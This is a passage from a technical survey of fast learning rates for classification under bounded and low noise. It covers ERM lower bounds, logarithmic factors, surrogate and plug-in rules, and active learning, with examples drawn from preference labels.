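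|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 51.6 to 48.4 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 55 to 45 | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 75 to 25 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 | 90 to 10 | 0.00125 | 0.0093 |

Without the logarithm, reaching an excess error of 0.01 takes a million labels at the slow rate, 100,000 at h = 0.1 and 12,500 at h = 0.8. But at this sample size, the logarithm cancels the whole benefit of the margin at h = 0.1 and makes the bound more than seven times larger at h = 0.8. So it matters whether the factor is necessary or just a weakness of the proof.

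Under low noise with fixed noise constants, the theorem gives ERM a rate of order (V·log(n/V)/n)^((1+a)/(2+a)). This is the rate for a finite list, with log M replaced by V·log(n/V).

The theorem also recovers Tsybakov's rate for classes with bracketing entropy of order ε^(−q), and it adds the dependence on the margin h. Under bounded noise, the excess error is of order (n·h^(1−q))^(−1/(1+q)), so a larger margin reduces the error less when the class is richer (larger q). For boundaries in the plane with two bounded derivatives, q = 1/2 and the rate is n^(−2/3)·h^(−1/3), so a tenfold increase in the margin reduces the error only by a factor of about 2.2.

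### Why no learner can do much better

Massart and Nédélec also prove that, for every class with V ≥ 2 and n ≥ V, every learner has some distribution with margin h on which its expected excess error is at least a constant times the smaller of √(V/n) and V/(nh).

To build that distribution, the proof uses V items that the class can label in every possible way. V − 1 of them have probability 2/(9nh²) each, and the last item, whose label is always 0, has the rest. On each of the V − 1 rare items, η is either (1 + h)/2 or (1 − h)/2. This gives 2^(V−1) possible distributions, and the learner isn't told which one produced its data.

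A rare item receives 2/(9h²) labels on average, too few to tell whether its labels are biased by h towards 1 or towards 0. Any learner therefore gets a constant fraction of the rare items wrong on average under at least one of the distributions. Each mistake adds h times the item's probability to the excess error, so the total is of order V·h/(nh²) = V/(nh). With constants included, the bound is (V − 1)/(54nh).

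The construction requires the rare items' probabilities to add up to at most 1, which holds when h ≥ √((V − 1)/n). For a smaller h, the same distributions with margin √((V − 1)/n) still satisfy the condition and give the slow rate.

With V = 100, n = 100,000 and h = 0.1, the rare items make up 2.2% of the data. The explicit lower bound is 0.00018, far below the 0.01 in the table, so the theory is much more informative about how the error scales with V, n and h than about the error on a particular dataset.

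### Total noise and noise near one half

Devroye and Lugosi's bound is √(LV/n) up to a logarithm, where L is the error of the best possible rule. If raters split 75 to 25 on every item, then L = 1/4 and h = 0.5. With the same V and n as before, and ignoring logarithms, their bound is 0.016 and the newer bound, V/(nh), is 0.002. The older bound would fall to the order of V/n only if about one label in a thousand were wrong. The newer bound is of that order, up to the logarithm, as long as h stays away from zero.

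But Devroye and Lugosi also proved that no learner can improve on √(LV/n) for every distribution with a given L. The results are compatible because L doesn't determine how the noise is spread across items. If L is 1/4, raters may split 75 to 25 on every item, or they may be unanimous on half of the items and almost evenly split on the other half. Learning can be slow in the second case.

The older bound is still better in some cases. Suppose raters are almost evenly split on 1% of items and unanimous on the rest. The margin h is then close to zero, so the bounded-noise theorem gives only the slow rate, 0.032. But L is about 0.005, so the older bound, √(LV/n), is about 0.0022.

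### Where the logarithm comes from

Whether the factor 1 + log(nh²/V) is necessary depends on the class. For the class of all 2^V ways of labelling V items, the logarithm of the number of rules is below V, and Massart and Nédélec show that ERM achieves V/(nh) without the factor.

Half-spaces are different. A half-space rule gives the label 1 when a weighted sum of d features exceeds a threshold, and this class has V = d + 1. For d ≥ 2 and h ≥ √(d/n), the expected excess error of any learner is, on some distribution with margin h, at least

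K·(1 − h)·(d/(nh))·(1 + log(nh²/d)).

The case d = 2 shows why. Suppose N equally likely items lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the others, so the class contains N rules that each give the label 1 to a single item. Suppose also that raters favour 1 on one unknown item and 0 on the others, with margin h on every item. About 1/h² labels would be enough to judge a single item. But among N items, some will collect an unusual number of 1s by chance, and ruling them all out takes about (log N)/h² labels per item. With n labels in total, the learner fails once N reaches about nh²/log(nh²). Missing the item on which raters favour 1 raises the error rate by h/N, which is about log(nh²)/(nh).

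With d features, the learner has to find about d/2 special items, because N points can be arranged in d dimensions so that half-spaces can cut off any d/2 of them. The argument also applies to preference data. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the rule that picks the answer with the higher reward is a half-space with threshold zero, and the same construction works with d − 1 in place of d.

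Massart and Nédélec did not know whether the factor 1 − h could be removed. We now know that it can't simply be removed, because with noiseless labels the vote over many ERM rules described earlier achieves V/n without a logarithm.

The half-space bound is for the worst distribution of items, and learning is easier under many others. Giné and Koltchinskii (2006), in *Concentration inequalities and asymptotic results for ratio type empirical processes*, replaced log(nh²/V) in the upper bound with log τ(V/(nh²)), where τ is a version of Kenneth Alexander's capacity function. τ(δ) depends on the rules that differ from the best one on at most a share δ of the items. It is the total share of items on which at least one of those rules differs from the best one, divided by δ.

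On the circle, a rule that differs from the best one on very few items can differ from it anywhere, so the collected set contains every item. τ(δ) then takes its maximum value, 1/δ, and the original logarithm returns. Among rules that pick the first answer if it is at least c words longer, those close to the best rule differ from it only on pairs just above or below the best cutoff. These pairs make up a share of at most 2δ, so τ is at most 2 and the logarithm disappears. Giné and Koltchinskii find the same for some classes of simple shapes, such as balls and rectangles, when the items are spread fairly evenly over a cube.

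Raginsky and Rakhlin proved lower bounds in terms of the same function in 2011. As *Localization of VC Classes* recounts, Hanneke and Yang (2015) found that, for every δ, the largest value τ(δ) can take over all distributions is the smaller of 1/δ and the star number s. The star number is the largest number of items for which the class contains a base rule and, for each item, another rule that differs from the base rule on that item and none of the others. The cutoff rules have s = 2. For half-spaces with two or more features, s is infinite, as the circle example shows.

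Even V and s together don't determine how much the logarithm contributes to the bound. Consider a class that can label V − 1 particular items in every way and can also single out any one item from an infinite collection. Its VC dimension is V and its star number is infinite, but the learner has only one item to search for, so the logarithm is added to V instead of multiplying it. With V = 100, n = 100,000 and h = 0.5, adding the logarithm makes the numerator of the bound about 110, whereas multiplying by it would make the numerator about 550.

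*Localization of VC Classes* therefore uses a more detailed measure, which counts how many clearly different rules fit into a small neighbourhood of a single rule. It uses this measure to prove an upper bound for ERM and, for classes that meet a mild regularity condition, a lower bound for every learner. The two bounds nearly match when h is not close to 0 or 1, so ERM is close to the best possible method in that range, and any remaining logarithm reflects the difficulty of the problem. For small h, the upper bound may still be too large by a factor of log(1/h).

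### Removing the logarithm under low noise

Under the low-noise condition, the known lower bound for any learner was of order (V/n)^((1+a)/(2+a)), again smaller than the guarantee for ERM by a logarithmic factor. This gap remained for twenty years, until Hanneke and colleagues closed it in August 2026 with a learner that matches the order of the lower bound for every VC class once n is large enough.

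To see how, imagine that the learner could see each item's margin |2η(x) − 1| and sort the items into regions. Let

h₀ = (V/n)^(1/(2+a)).

The target rate (V/n)^((1+a)/(2+a)) is then h₀^(1+a). By the low-noise condition, items with margin below h₀ make up a share of at most about h₀^a. Running ERM on this region alone, without using any information about the margin, gives an excess error of order √(V·h₀^a/n), which equals h₀^(1+a). The slow-rate bound has no logarithm, so ERM already achieves the target rate in this region.

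Region k contains the items whose margin is between 2^k·h₀ and twice that. The bounded-noise theorem gives ERM an error on this region of order V/(n·2^k·h₀) times a logarithm. The logarithm's argument is n times the region's share times the squared margin, divided by V, which is roughly 2^(k(2+a)). The logarithm is therefore proportional to (2 + a)·k, and the region contributes about (2 + a)·k/2^k times h₀^(1+a). Since k/2^k shrinks quickly, the contributions from all regions sum to a constant times the target.

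The usual bound for ERM has an extra logarithm because it combines the smallest margin with the largest logarithm, even though they belong to different items. Once the margin reaches about h₀·log(n/V), a single region can hold all the remaining items, because the larger margin offsets the full logarithm. There are therefore very few regions, only six by the paper's formula when n/V = 1,000.

A real learner can't see the margins. The algorithm, called MERIT (for "Massart" Error Regions Isolation under Tsybakov noise), finds the regions by comparing rules:

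1. Keep only the rules whose training error on the current region is close to the lowest.
2. Look for two of these rules that disagree on many items. Both are nearly as good as the best rule, so their disagreements cost little in total, and the items involved must be close to coin flips on average.
3. Move those items to a noisier region, and repeat with fresh labels until no such pair is left. The remaining items then behave almost as if they had bounded noise.
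4. Start again inside the noisier region, with a smaller margin.
5. At the end, run ERM on each region separately and output any rule in the class whose training error is close to the lowest on every region.

With high probability the best possible rule passes all of these tests, so there is always something to output.

MERIT must be given the desired confidence, the noise constant and the value of a in advance, whereas ERM needs none of them. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a learner could do without them, and what the best possible expected excess error is. The sample size is a bigger obstacle to using MERIT. The proof requires n to be at least of order V·(4(2 + a))^(8(2+a)). For a = 1, the value that a smooth logistic score gives, this is about 8 × 10²⁵ labels for each unit of V. The result settles the rate, but MERIT is not a practical way to train a model.

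### Why the half-space bound still stands

A problem with a fixed margin h satisfies the low-noise condition for every finite a, so the new upper bound also applies to half-spaces with bounded noise. The two bounds for half-spaces then seem to contradict each other, because the lower bound has a logarithm and the upper bound does not.

For any fixed a, the new bound falls like n^(−(1+a)/(2+a)), which is slower than log(n)/n. A larger a brings the rate closer to 1/n, but the constant in the bound and the required n both grow without limit as a increases. Even without its constant, the new bound exceeds V/n by a factor of (n/V)^(1/(2+a)). To push this factor below log(n/V), a would have to grow roughly like log(n/V)/log log(n/V). At that value, the proof would require n/V to be larger than about its own eighth power, which is impossible.

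The hardest noise level also differs between the two conditions. Searching for special items with margin u adds an error of about V/(nu) times a logarithm. Under low noise, this error is largest at margins around h₀, where so few items are available that the logarithm is only a constant. Bounded noise excludes every margin below h, so the error is largest at h, where the whole dataset can consist of such items and the logarithm is large. Hanneke and colleagues note that as a goes to infinity, MERIT becomes a single run of ERM on all the data.

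### When the best rule lies outside the class

The results so far assume that the class contains the best possible rule. Let e₀ be the smallest excess error in the class. Massart and Nédélec show that if e₀ is above zero, ERM's bound grows by 2e₀. Any factor above 1 can replace the 2, but the constant K gets larger as that factor approaches 1. Finding the rule with the fewest training mistakes can take impractically long, so a learner may stop early. If the rule it returns has a training error rate within ρ of the lowest in the class, the bound grows by 2ρ.

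This is consistent with Lecué's result that a term of order √(e₀·log M/n) is unavoidable in general for ERM on a finite list under bounded noise. The square root of a product is at most the average of the two factors, so that term is at most e₀/2 plus a term of order 1/n, and an error bound with 2e₀ in place of e₀ absorbs it. The fast rate therefore holds only if we accept an error within a constant factor of that of the best rule in the class.

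With V = 100, n = 100,000, h = 0.5 and e₀ = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 + 0.002, ignoring constants and logarithms in the second term. Nearly all of the bound comes from the limits of the class, so more labels would hardly help, but a richer class might. Raising V to 1,000 increases the second term from 0.002 to 0.02, so the larger class improves the bound if it lowers e₀ by more than 0.009. At the slow rate, the same change would increase that term from 0.032 to 0.1, and e₀ would have to fall by more than 0.034. A good margin thus makes it worthwhile to use a richer class with the same number of labels.

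## 2006 to 2025: from counting errors to trainable losses

The guarantees so far are for learners that find the rule with the fewest training mistakes, which is intractable for many useful classes. Gradient descent cannot minimize a neural network's mistake count either, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no predictions. Practical systems instead minimize a surrogate loss, which is a smooth or convex stand-in for the count, or they estimate η(x) and check whether the estimate is above 1/2. The noise conditions still speed up learning in both cases, but the learner now has to model η reasonably well, whereas ERM only needs a class that contains the best possible rule.

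### What a surrogate loss costs

Suppose the learner gives each item x a score s(x), and its rule returns 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. Let z be s(x) if the label is 1 and −s(x) if the label is 0, so a positive z means the rule agrees with the label. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)). If the score is the reward gap r₁ − r₂, this loss is the negative log probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the label, so fitting that model by maximum likelihood means minimizing the logistic loss.

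A low surrogate loss is only useful if it implies few errors. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) worked out the exact relation in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. For a loss ℓ and an item with weight w = |2η(x) − 1|, a score s has average loss η·ℓ(s) + (1 − η)·ℓ(−s). Let ψ(w) be the smallest amount by which the average loss of a score on the wrong side of zero can exceed that of the best score. If ℓ is convex with a negative slope at zero, the wrong-side score with the lowest average loss is zero itself, so ψ(w) is ℓ(0) minus the average loss of the best score.

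A wrong call therefore adds w to the expected error and at least ψ(w) to the expected loss. Let e be the excess error of the rule, and let S be the excess surrogate loss, which is the expected loss minus the lowest that any score function achieves. Since ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, Jensen's inequality gives

ψ(e) = ψ( E[w·1{wrong call}] ) ≤ E[ψ(w)·1{wrong call}] ≤ S.

| Loss | ℓ(z) | ψ(w) | Bound on e |
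|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | w | S |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | w² | √S |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 1 − √(1 − w²) | √(2S) |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | ½(1 + w)·ln(1 + w) + ½(1 − w)·ln(1 − w) | √(2S) |

The square root comes from items whose labels are nearly coin flips. With η = 0.51, a score just below zero adds 0.02 to the error but only 0.0002 to the logistic loss. If every item is like this, a model can be within 0.0002 of the lowest possible logistic loss and still predict the less likely label for every item. Bartlett and colleagues proved that ψ is the best possible function in this inequality, so no bound that holds for all distributions can avoid the square root.

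The slope condition at zero matters too. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2z) for negative z and e^(−z) for positive z. It is convex and decreasing, but it has a kink at zero, so the best score is zero whenever η is between 1/3 and 2/3. Minimizing this loss therefore cannot identify the majority label on those items, however much data there is.

### Bounded noise makes the bound linear

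Because ψ is convex, the ratio ψ(w)/w never falls as w grows. Under bounded noise every wrong call has w ≥ h, so it adds at least ψ(h)/h times as much to the loss as it adds to the error. Summing over wrong calls gives

e ≤ (h/ψ(h))·S.

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, states this bound for the quadratic, exponential and logistic losses over all measurable score functions, on the condition that S ≤ ψ(h). The short argument above doesn't need this condition, but it identifies when bounded noise improves the guarantee. If S is larger than ψ(h), the linear bound still holds, but the general bound is smaller.

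For the logistic loss with h = 0.5, ψ(h) is about 0.131 and the bound is e ≤ 3.8·S. A model with an excess logistic loss S of 0.001 has an excess error e of at most 0.0038, compared with 0.045 under the square-root bound. With h = 0.1, the bound is e ≤ 20·S, which is tighter than the square-root bound only when S is below 0.005.

Zhong checked by simulation that the linear bound is tight when labels are noiseless, and it is also tight for every other h. To see this, suppose a share p of the items have weight h and scores just on the wrong side of zero, while all other items have their best scores. Then e = p·h and S is nearly p·ψ(h), so the two sides of the bound are nearly equal.

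### Low noise improves the exponent

Under the low-noise condition some wrong calls are cheap in surrogate loss, but they can't add much to the error. Choose a weight v and split the wrong calls there. Those with weight below v add at most v·D to the error, where D is the probability that the rule differs from the best possible one, and the low-noise condition gives D ≤ B·e^α with α = a/(1 + a). Those with weight at least v add at most (v/ψ(v))·S, by the argument for bounded noise. For the logistic loss ψ(v) ≥ v²/2, so

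e ≤ v·B·e^α + 2S/v.

Setting v = e^(1−α)/(2B) makes the first term e/2. Solving for e gives

e ≤ (8B·S)^(1/(2−α)),

and 1/(2 − α) = (1 + a)/(2 + a), which is the exponent that ERM gets on a finite list of rules. Bartlett and colleagues prove the result for any loss that passes the test at zero, and the learner does not have to know a.

Exact ties make it harder for ERM to compare rules, but they don't affect this conversion from surrogate loss to error.

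### How fast the surrogate loss falls

For a strictly convex loss and a convex class of score functions, S can shrink much faster than n^(−1/2) whatever the noise. If two score functions have nearly the same expected loss but differ on many items, their average has a clearly lower loss than either. So any function whose loss is close to the minimum must be close to the best function in the class, and the difference between their losses then has a small variance. The shape of the loss therefore provides the same link between variance and excess that bounded noise provides for error counts.

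For a small class that contains the best score function, the excess logistic loss falls like 1/n and the excess error like n^(−(1+a)/(2+a)), both up to a logarithmic factor. Bartlett and colleagues tested the rate for the excess surrogate loss on simulated data with ten features, between 10 and 10,000 labels, and several noise exponents. For losses curved at least as strongly as a quadratic, the excess surrogate loss fell like 1/n once n was large, and results were similar for every noise exponent they tried. For a flatter loss, the predicted rate is n^(−0.7), and the results matched it less closely.

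Unlike the logistic loss, the hinge loss has a linear conversion to error at any noise level. But it is piecewise linear, so the averaging argument fails and the excess hinge loss generally falls at the slow rate. Low noise makes a faster rate possible. In *Simultaneous Adaptation to the Margin and to Complexity in Classification*, Lecué (2007) weights the vote of each of M rules by e^(−2k), where k is the number of training mistakes the rule makes. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess error is at most about twice that of the best of the M rules plus a constant times n^(−(1+a)/(2+a)). The noise condition therefore speeds up the conversion for the logistic loss and the learning for the hinge loss, and both end up with the same exponent.

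Convergence is slower for rich classes, such as the weighted sums of simple rules built by AdaBoost and other boosting algorithms. If the simple rules have VC dimension V and their weights have a fixed total size, Bartlett and colleagues show that S falls like n^(−(V+2)/(2(V+1))), apart from any misfit between the class and η. For V = 10 this is about n^(−0.55). The excess error then falls like n^(−0.55) under bounded noise but only like n^(−0.36) for a = 1, which is slower than the "slow" rate. The comparison with ERM is not quite fair, because the weighted sums can have unlimited VC dimension, in which case ERM over the same class has no guarantee.

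### When no score in the class fits η

All of this requires the class to contain a score function whose loss is close to the lowest possible. That is a much stronger requirement than containing the best possible rule, as a small example shows.

Suppose there are three equally common items with a single feature x, and raters behave as follows.

| Feature x | η | Probability from the fitted logistic model |
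|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The class consists of the scores b + c·x and contains the best possible rule, for example with b = −1 and c = 2. Bounded noise holds with h = 0.1, but no straight line fits an η that rises and then falls. With unlimited data, logistic regression converges to roughly 0.57 − 0.03x, which is positive on all three items. It therefore misclassifies the first item, giving an excess error of 0.067, while ERM over the same class would soon find the best rule.

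H-consistency bounds are an attempt to account for this. The H stands for the class of score functions, and the bounds compare a learner with the best function in that class instead of the best possible function. They include a term called the minimizability gap, which is the lowest expected loss of any single function in the class minus the average of the lowest losses the class can reach on each item separately. In the example, the class can give any one item its ideal score but can't do so for all three at once. The gap is 0.10 however many labels the learner has. The resulting bound on the excess error is √(2 × 0.10), or about 0.45, which is valid but far above the true value of 0.067.

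Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, carry the low-noise exponent over to this setting. If the class contains the best possible rule, the excess error is at most a constant times

(excess surrogate loss within the class + minimizability gap)^((1+a)/(2+a))

for the logistic, exponential and truncated quadratic losses. When every score function is allowed, the gap vanishes and this becomes the 2006 result with a better constant. They also extend the bound to more than two labels. The gap stays inside the bracket, however, so favourable noise doesn't repair a poor fit. A richer model might, which is one reason to expect these bounds to be more informative for large neural networks than for linear scores.

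### A noise condition that depends on the class

The low-noise condition counts every item near a coin flip, even if no rule in the class would get it wrong. Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, propose counting only the items that matter to the class. Let μ(t, x) be the cost of using rule t on item x, which is |2η(x) − 1| if t differs from the best possible rule there and 0 otherwise. Their condition, model margin noise, requires

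P( 0 < μ(t, X) ≤ u ) ≤ B·u^a for every rule t in the class and every u > 0.

The low-noise condition implies the new condition, because a wrong prediction adds little expected error only where η(x) is near 1/2. Their counterexample to the converse is η(x) = 1/2 + c·x^β, with items spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of items with η(x) within u of 1/2 is proportional to u^(1/β), so for any chosen a, a large enough β breaks the low-noise condition. The new condition still holds if the class contains only the best possible rule, which always returns 1, because μ is then always zero.

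The new condition can also help when the learner has more than one rule to choose from. In the earlier example, the rules were "pick the first answer if it is at least c words longer", with c between 0 and 50. Suppose people are almost evenly split only on pairs in which the first answer is 200 words longer, and a bare majority prefers that answer. Every rule picks the first answer on those pairs, so the new condition does not apply to them.

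Under this condition, Mohri and Zhong prove the same bound as before, again assuming that the class contains the best possible rule. The advance is smaller than it looks, because their proof uses the condition only to show that D ≤ B·e^α for rules in the class. This is the Bernstein condition from 2004 to 2006, which is weaker still. The earlier class of two rules, "always pick the first answer" and "always pick the second", satisfies the Bernstein condition with α = 1. Model margin noise fails there whenever low noise does, because "always pick the second" is wrong on every pair. The main advantage of model margin noise is probably that it is easier to check, since it describes items instead of averages.

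### Estimating η and cutting at one half

The other practical method is a plug-in rule, which returns 1 when an estimate η̂(x) of η(x) is at least 1/2. Let Q = E[(η̂(X) − η(X))²] be the mean squared error of the estimate. A short argument, which we call the splitting lemma, bounds the excess error in terms of Q.

If the plug-in rule disagrees with the Bayes rule at x, then η̂(x) and η(x) are on opposite sides of 1/2, so |η̂(x) − η(x)| is at least |η(x) − 1/2|. For any u > 0, we can split these disagreements into those where |η(x) − 1/2| is at most u and those where it is larger.

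- Items within u of 1/2 make up a share of at most C·u^a, and each wrong call costs at most 2u. Together they add at most 2C·u^(1+a).
- On any other item, a wrong call costs 2|η(x) − 1/2|, which is at most 2|η̂(x) − η(x)|. Since |η̂(x) − η(x)| is above u, this is at most 2(η̂(x) − η(x))²/u. Together these items add at most 2Q/u.

The total is

e ≤ 2C·u^(1+a) + 2Q/u.

The terms are equal at u = (Q/C)^(1/(2+a)), which gives

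e ≤ 4·C^(1/(2+a))·Q^((1+a)/(2+a)).

When a = 0, the exponent is 1/2 because the extra error from a wrong call is at most twice the error of the estimate. As a grows, the exponent approaches 1. Under bounded noise, we can take u just below h/2, so the first term vanishes and e ≤ 4Q/h.

*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* proves a slightly more general version. The exponent matches the one for surrogate losses because Q is closely related to excess surrogate loss. The quadratic loss (1 − z)² with score 2η̂(x) − 1 has excess loss exactly 4Q, and the excess logistic loss of a model that predicts η̂ is at least 2Q. A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model is therefore estimating η. The same split appears in the theory of rewards.

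### Why plug-in rules can do better than this

The splitting lemma gives a loose bound because it covers the worst case, in which all of the estimate's error falls on the items where it does the most harm. Suppose Q = 0.0001, so that the estimate is typically off by 0.01, and let a = 1 and C = 1. The lemma then bounds the excess error by 0.0086. But if the estimate is never off by more than 0.01, the rule can be wrong only on items whose label probability is within 0.01 of 1/2. These items make up at most 1% of the data, and a wrong decision on one raises the chance of error there by at most 0.02, so the excess error is at most 0.0002.

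Real estimates are somewhere in between, since large errors are possible on any item but very unlikely. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* assumes that, for every item x and every δ > 0, the estimate is off by δ or more with probability at most a constant times exp(−c·m·δ²). Here m is roughly the number of labels that inform the estimate at x. Items within 1/√m of a coin flip add at most a constant times m^(−(1+a)/2) to the excess error. Moving out to twice that distance, and then twice again, increases the number of items and the cost of a mistake by fixed factors each time. But the probability of a mistake shrinks so fast that the sum over all distances is still of order

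m^(−(1+a)/2).

How large m can be depends on what the learner may assume about η. If η has β derivatives and items are points in d dimensions, we can estimate η(x) from the labels of nearby items. A small neighbourhood contains too few labels and a large one mixes items with different η. The best compromise has m of order n^(2β/(2β+d)), so the excess error is of order

n^(−β(1+a)/(2β+d)).

With β = 2, d = 2 and a = 1 this is n^(−2/3), whereas the splitting lemma would give n^(−4/9).

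If η follows a logistic model with a fixed number of weights, every label contributes to every estimate, and m can be proportional to n. Under the usual regularity conditions, the excess error for a = 1 then falls like 1/n even though bounded noise fails, compared with ERM's general guarantee of n^(−2/3). The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the logistic model is correct, and the three-item example shows what can happen when it isn't.

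### Rates beyond 1/n

For smooth η, the exponent β(1 + a)/(2β + d) exceeds 1 when (a − 1)β > d. The paper gives the condition as aβ > d, but with a = 1, β = 2 and d = 1 the exponent is only 4/5. An exponent above 1 therefore requires a > 1, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth η, because a is at most 1 if η crosses 1/2 gradually in a region full of items, as it does with a logistic score. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* proves that η cannot cross 1/2 inside the populated region when the exponent exceeds 1.

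Its example has items spread evenly over a ball, with η(x) = 1/2 − c·‖x‖². Here η touches 1/2 at the centre without crossing it, and a = d/2, so rates faster than 1/n are possible in three or more dimensions. But the best possible rule returns 0 everywhere except at the centre, and such rates seem to need problems with almost no boundary to learn.

They also need items to be reasonably dense wherever they occur. If the density may approach zero, some regions have too few labels, and the best achievable rate drops to n^(−(1+a)β/((2+a)β+d)), which is never faster than 1/n. For β = 2, d = 2 and a = 1, the rate is n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−2/3).

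### Exponential decay with a hard margin

Bounded noise, often called a hard margin in this literature, allows much faster decay. The plug-in rule is then wrong on an item only if the estimate is off by at least h/2, so the learner only needs a fixed level of accuracy. In the simplest case, each item on a fixed list receives m labels, and by Hoeffding's inequality the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−m·h²/2). For h = 0.5, this bound is 0.0019 with 50 labels per item and 0.000004 with 100.

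The same holds for a smooth η. The learner can use a neighbourhood of fixed size, small enough that η varies by less than h/2 within it, so the number of labels inside grows in proportion to n. The excess error then falls like e^(−cn) for some constant c > 0. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* proves this for any degree of smoothness, provided items are dense wherever they occur.

However, a continuous η can't jump from (1 − h)/2 to (1 + h)/2. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, items whose majority label is 1 must be at least h/L away from items whose majority label is 0. Clearly distinct categories might be this far apart, but pairs of chatbot answers whose quality varies continuously probably aren't.

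Methods other than local averages can also achieve exponential rates. Koltchinskii and Beznosova (2005), in *Exponential Convergence Rates in Classification*, gave conditions under which minimizing a convex loss plus a penalty on complicated functions does so. Cabannes and Vigogna, in *A Case of Exponential Convergence Rates for SVM*, note that the known results covered smooth losses with a hard margin. They present a case of exponential rates for support vector machines, which use the hinge loss.

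These rates are consistent with Massart and Nédélec's lower bound of order V/(nh), which also holds under bounded noise. That bound relies on items that become rarer as n grows and whose labels carry no information about one another. The density assumption excludes such items, and smoothness lets the learner use the labels of an item's neighbours. For one fixed distribution over a finite list of items, the error eventually falls exponentially, but only once the rarest items that matter have received about 1/h² labels each.

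## 2006 to 2022: choosing which labels to buy, and declining to answer

So far the learner has received labels for randomly drawn items, which is called passive learning. But unlabelled items are usually cheap and labels are not, so it makes sense to let the learner choose which items people label. This is called active learning. A learner's label complexity is the number of labels it needs to reduce the excess error to a target ε with high probability. Under bounded noise, passive learning needs about V/(hε) labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

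Without noise, choosing which pairs to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For example, a cutoff rule picks the first answer if it is at least c words longer than the second. If the pairs are sorted by their difference in length, the labels switch from 0 to 1 at c, and a binary search finds the switch with about log₂(1/ε) labels. For ε = 0.001, that is 10 labels instead of about 1,000. But if the labels are noisy, one wrong label would send the search into the wrong half for good.

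### Querying only where plausible rules disagree

The standard remedy is to discard rules more cautiously. The learner starts with the whole class and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a fresh batch of unlabelled items, larger than the last one.
2. Buy labels only for the items on which at least two of the remaining rules differ. These items form the disagreement region.
3. Discard every rule that makes clearly more mistakes on these labels than the best remaining rule.

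Labels outside the disagreement region would be useless for comparing the remaining rules, since those rules all make the same prediction there.

To see what one round costs, suppose the remaining rules have excess error of at most about e and differ from the best possible rule on at most a share D of items. By the variance argument behind the fast rates, it takes about V·D/e² random items to tell which of these rules have an excess error above e/2. If the disagreement region contains a share Δ of all items, the learner has to buy labels for only that share of them, so the round costs about

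V·D·Δ/e² labels.

Under bounded noise, D is at most e/h. We still need to bound Δ, which can be much larger than D because different rules may differ from the best one on different items. The disagreement coefficient, written τ, measures how much larger. It is the largest value of the capacity function τ(δ) over all δ above a chosen minimum. That function, which also appears in the passive bounds, is the share of items on which some rule within δ of the best one differs from it, divided by δ.

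Now Δ ≤ τ·D ≤ τe/h, and the cost of a round is at most about

V·(e/h)·(τe/h)/e² = τV/h².

Comparing rules takes more items as the rules improve, but under bounded noise better rules must agree more closely with the best one, so a smaller share of those items needs labels. The e therefore cancels, and each halving of the error takes the same number of labels, for a total of about τV·log(1/ε)/h². The factor τ multiplies this whole bound, whereas in passive learning it appears only inside a logarithm.

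For the cutoff rules, V = 1 and τ is at most 2. Ignoring constants, the two methods compare as follows.

| h | Target ε | Random items | Chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 20,000 | 106 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

In the third row, choosing the items saves nothing. The disagreement region starts to shrink only when e falls below about h/τ, which is 0.05 here, so a target of 0.01 leaves little room for savings.

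### Classes with too many places to look

Some classes have a large τ. Suppose each rule picks the first answer when the difference in length falls inside that rule's interval, and the best rule's interval is empty. Every rule with a short interval then disagrees with the best rule on only a few items, but together these rules disagree with it on all the items. Even with noiseless labels, finding an interval that contains a share ε of the items takes about 1/ε labels, because each label of 0 rules out only the intervals that contain that item.

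*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) shows that the star number s determines how much choosing which items to label can help when the distribution of items can be anything. Under bounded noise, the number of labels needed is at most the smaller of s/h² and V/(hε), up to logarithmic factors. If s is infinite, as it is for half-spaces with two or more features, choosing the items saves almost nothing on the worst distribution. It can save much more on other distributions. For half-spaces through the origin and items spread evenly over a sphere, τ stays bounded as ε shrinks, so the number of labels needed grows only like a power of log(1/ε), which the literature calls exponential savings.

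### Low noise and knowing when to give up

Under the low-noise condition, D is at most a constant times e^α, with α = a/(1 + a). The same calculation gives a cost per round of about τV·e^(−2/(1+a)). This grows as e shrinks, so the last round dominates and the total is about

τV·ε^(−2/(1+a)), compared with V·ε^(−(2+a)/(1+a)) for passive learning.

For the cutoff rules with a = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 2,000 labels instead of 32,000. Rui Castro and Robert Nowak had already found that active learning improves the rate for cutoff rules, but their method required the noise exponent as an input. They also proved a lower bound that rules out exponential savings under low noise in general.

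If τ is as large as 1/D, the disagreement region contains every item and this bound is no better than the passive one. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) reduces the number of labels needed in some cases by letting the learner skip part of the region at random. Hanneke and Yang showed that low noise lets a learner save labels for every class of finite VC dimension. Their learner divides the items into cells on which the best rule is nearly constant, then buys labels within each cell until the majority is clear. If that takes too long, it gives up on the cell, since a wrong answer there would add little error. It then treats the majorities it has found as noiseless labels.

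| a | Random items | Chosen items, s finite | Chosen items, s infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | ε^(−5/3) | ε^(−4/3) | ε^(−4/3) |
| 1 | ε^(−3/2) | ε^(−1) | ε^(−1) |
| 3 | ε^(−5/4) | ε^(−1/2) | ε^(−1) |
| ∞ | ε^(−1) | a power of log(1/ε) | ε^(−1) |

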